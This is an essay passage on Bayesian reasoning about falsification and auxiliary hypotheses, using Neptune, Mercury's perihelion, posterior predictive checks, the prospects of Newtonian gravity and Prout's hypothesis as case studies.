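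Deborah Mayo objects more broadly that, with suitable numbers, the method can justify whatever scientists happened to do, so it doesn't show where the fault lies. It does show that blaming an auxiliary assumption can be rational, but not that the assumption was false. Gelman and Shalizi note that scientists can often find evidence that bears on the theory or the auxiliary assumption separately. For the Moon, such evidence eventually came from laser measurements using reflectors left by astronauts. These show that the Moon is receding by about 3.8 centimetres a year, as it should if tidal friction is slowing the Earth.

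### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus was also straying from its calculated path. A few astronomers suspected that Newton's law was wrong. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. Each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. Le Verrier's letter reached the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846, and that evening Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

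The mathematician George Pólya estimated how strong this success was as evidence. A random point has one chance in 180 of falling within a degree of a given spot if it is chosen from the circle along which the planets move, and one chance in about 13,000 if it is chosen from the whole sky. The first figure is fairer because astronomers expected a planet to lie near that circle, and it gives a likelihood ratio of up to 180 to 1 over a lucky guess. Even that ratio is cautious, because it assumes there was a planet to find.

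Costa analyses an earlier stage, when astronomers had only the irregularities in Uranus's motion. He treats them as the pattern that a planet would produce plus random error, and calls the resulting Bayes factor extremely large, though he gives no figure. But this factor compares an unseen planet with random error, not with a different law of gravity that someone might have adjusted to produce the same irregularities. The sighting of Neptune distinguished between those two explanations, because an altered law would not have put a planet in that part of the sky.

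Thirteen years later Le Verrier tried the same remedy for Mercury. As Arbital points out, the two anomalies look logically the same. In both cases, Newton's law and a list of known bodies implied the wrong motion. If one such failure were enough to refute the law, the motion of Uranus would already have refuted it, and the discovery of Neptune could not have restored it. The difference was that astronomers found Neptune when they looked for it, but never found Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's motion.

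### Does a theory fall only to a rival?

Costa concludes that falsification is elimination by a better theory. On his account, an anomaly is a result that a theory makes improbable, and it does not count against that theory until another theory makes it much more probable. The first theory is then eliminated, meaning that its posterior probability is negligible compared with its rival's. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for 56 years before general relativity explained it, and most of them kept using Newton's theory during that time. A test is severe if the theories give its outcome very different probabilities. Costa finds much the same account in Popper's later writings, but without the mathematics.

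Gelman and Shalizi disagree, and they appeal to the same period of history. By 1900 physicists had evidence from Mercury's orbit, the failure to detect any motion of the Earth through the ether, and puzzling measurements of light and heat. They argue this evidence clearly showed that Newtonian physics could not survive unmodified, although neither relativity nor quantum mechanics existed yet. Physicists today likewise agree, without having a replacement, that general relativity and the Standard Model can't both be exactly right, because the two are incompatible.

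Their alternative is to check a model directly against the data:

1. Fit the model, which gives a posterior distribution for its adjustable parameters.
2. Draw parameter values from that distribution and use them to simulate many new sets of data.
3. Choose a feature of the data, T, and see how often the simulated value exceeds the real one.

In symbols, the last step calculates

Pr( T(y_rep) > T(y) | y )

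where y is the real data and y_rep is a simulated set. If the real value lies beyond almost all the simulated ones, the model has failed in that respect. Often a graph is enough.

Gelman and the political scientist Gary King, for example, studied what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. Their first model assumed that redrawing shifts the bias towards one party by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, they saw that a state's earlier bias predicted its later bias much better if the districts had stayed the same. The constant shift was plainly wrong, and they rejected it before they had another model. With the model they then built, they found that redrawing had mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

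Gelman adds that the aim is to learn *how* a model is false rather than whether it is, since every model in social science is false and enough data will always reveal it. In *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, he also rejects the idea that a model can only be "dethroned by a competing model" and never falsified directly.

A Bayesian could answer that choosing which feature to check already involves a rough idea of a rival. That is partly right, but a rough idea is not a theory with a likelihood, and the graph of the districts showed the bad fit before such a theory existed. For models like that one, Gelman and Shalizi seem to me to describe good practice. Their method is less decisive for a theory with a long record of success. A direct check would have shown a bad fit for both Uranus and Mercury, without indicating that the law should survive one failure and not the other.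 A failed check also does not logically refute a model, since the model still gives the data some probability.

### Could Newton's theory come back?

Arbital argues that Newton's theory has no realistic prospect of returning, even if general relativity turns out to be wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. Einstein's theory gives Mercury's motion a much higher probability than Newton's does.
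2. Any theory that replaces Einstein's will have to account for Mercury about as well as his does.
3. It will do so in a way that is not Newtonian.

Newton's theory will therefore also be at a large disadvantage to whatever theory succeeds Einstein's. If the data on Mercury's orbit favour Einstein's theory over Newton's by 1,000 to 1, and the successor fits those data equally well, they also favour the successor over Newton's theory by 1,000 to 1.

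The second premise is reasonable if scientists choose the successor on all the evidence, though a successor could fit Mercury's orbit slightly worse and make up for it by fitting other evidence better. The first is more open to doubt, because it depends on the measured advance and on the calculation of how much the known bodies contribute to it. Dicke's claim about the Sun's shape affected only 4 of the 43 arcseconds, but if a much larger correction were needed, the argument could no longer use Mercury.

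Mercury is no longer the only evidence, however. Newton's theory also fails for the bending of starlight, gravitational waves, and the clocks on navigation satellites, which gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground. These tests use different instruments and different calculations. If five such tests each had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all five were faulty would be one in ten billion.

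New trouble for general relativity would not necessarily help Newton's theory. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most physicists infer unseen matter, and some suspect that the law of gravity is wrong. But gravity there is so weak that Einstein's theory and Newton's predict nearly the same speeds, so if the law did fail there, it would count against both. Newton's theory could gain on Einstein's only where their predictions differ and Newton's is closer to what is observed. The case against its return is therefore very strong, though Arbital's claim that we can be "sure" the theory is wrong goes too far if "sure" means giving it a probability of zero.

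All this concerns Newton's theory as an exact law. The claim that planets move *very nearly* as Newton's laws imply is a different hypothesis, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. In a century Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun, while the direction of its perihelion departs from the Newtonian calculation by 43 arcseconds. General relativity implies that Newton's laws are accurate when gravity is weak and speeds are well below that of light. Any successor to general relativity will have to imply the same, because it must also account for the observations that support Newton's laws in those conditions. Engineers can still use Newton's laws for bridges and most spacecraft.

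### What a comeback takes

A theory at odds of one to a million needs a likelihood ratio of a million to 1 in its favour to get back to even odds, and 99 million to 1 to reach a probability of 99%. With bell-curve errors, a ratio of a million to 1 requires the reigning theory's prediction to be off by at least 5.3 sigma even if the other theory predicts the result exactly. If we allow a 1% chance of a fault, which limited the ratio from one experiment to about 4,000 to 1, no single experiment can restore even odds, but two independent ones could.

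Dorling's account of two experiments on quantum theory shows a recovery of this kind on a smaller scale. Quantum theory predicts correlations between separated particles that rival local hidden-variable theories rule out. In the 1970s Richard Holt looked for the correlations and did not find them. Dorling supposes that quantum theory began with a probability of 45%, and that Holt's apparatus had an 80% chance of being sensitive enough. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 14%, and the probability that his apparatus was sensitive enough to 69%. John Clauser then detected the correlations with a different apparatus. On Dorling's assumptions, Clauser's result favours quantum theory by about 50 to 1 and raises its probability to 89%.

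A theory can also recover without any new evidence in its favour, if an assumption behind the original ratio turns out to be false. Suppose two theories start at even odds and a measurement favours one by a million to 1. If we then learn that the instrument was not connected, the ratio becomes 1 to 1 and the odds are even again. The Standard Model recovered from the muon's 5.8 sigma discrepancy in a similar way, when theorists revised the prediction.

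Bayes' rule limits how often we should expect this. Averaged over everything we might learn, the future probability of a theory must equal its present probability:

Σ P(x) · P(T | x) = P(T)

T is the theory, and the sum runs over all possible results x. If the theory has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it will ever climb to 50% is at most two in a million, because otherwise the average would exceed one in a million. If one in a hundred theories that scientists had put at a million to one against later recovered, the scientists must have been far too confident.

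The best-known recovery of a hypothesis in chemistry is that of one published by the English physician William Prout in 1815. He proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole number of times that of hydrogen, and later suggested that the other elements were made from hydrogen. Many weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed the measurements, which was reasonable in 1815 but became less plausible as techniques improved. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had started out very confident in the hypothesis, dismissed it as an illusion.

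If chemists measured chlorine's weight as 35.46 with a sigma of 0.01, their result was 46 sigma from the nearest whole number. The bell-curve formula then gives a best-case ratio of about 10⁴⁵⁹ to 1 against Prout. Some of his defenders proposed a half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight as the basic unit. That accommodated chlorine, but every weight is within 0.125 of a multiple of 0.25, so the revised hypothesis predicted very little.

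The overall closeness of the atomic weights to whole numbers still counted in Prout's favour. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of such close agreement arising by chance was no more than about one in a thousand. The explanation came after 1913, when Frederick Soddy introduced the idea of isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights. Francis Aston then separated isotopes with a new instrument and found that chlorine is a mixture. About three-quarters of its atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5.

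The chemists had measured correctly but wrongly assumed that all the atoms in a pure element weigh the same. Prout's supporters, who blamed the balances, had made the same assumption. Correcting it removed the need for evidence of 10⁴⁵⁹ to 1 in Prout's favour, which nobody ever found.

Prout's hypothesis survives only in a modified form. Every nucleus contains a whole number of protons and neutrons, which have nearly equal masses. But an atom of the lighter kind of chlorine weighs 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, not 35, mainly because particles lose some mass when they bind together in a nucleus. A chemist in 1860 could not have foreseen this, but could have allowed a 1% chance that some unnoticed error had put the measured weight anywhere within a range of one unit. The likelihood ratio against Prout would then have been about 4,000 to 1.
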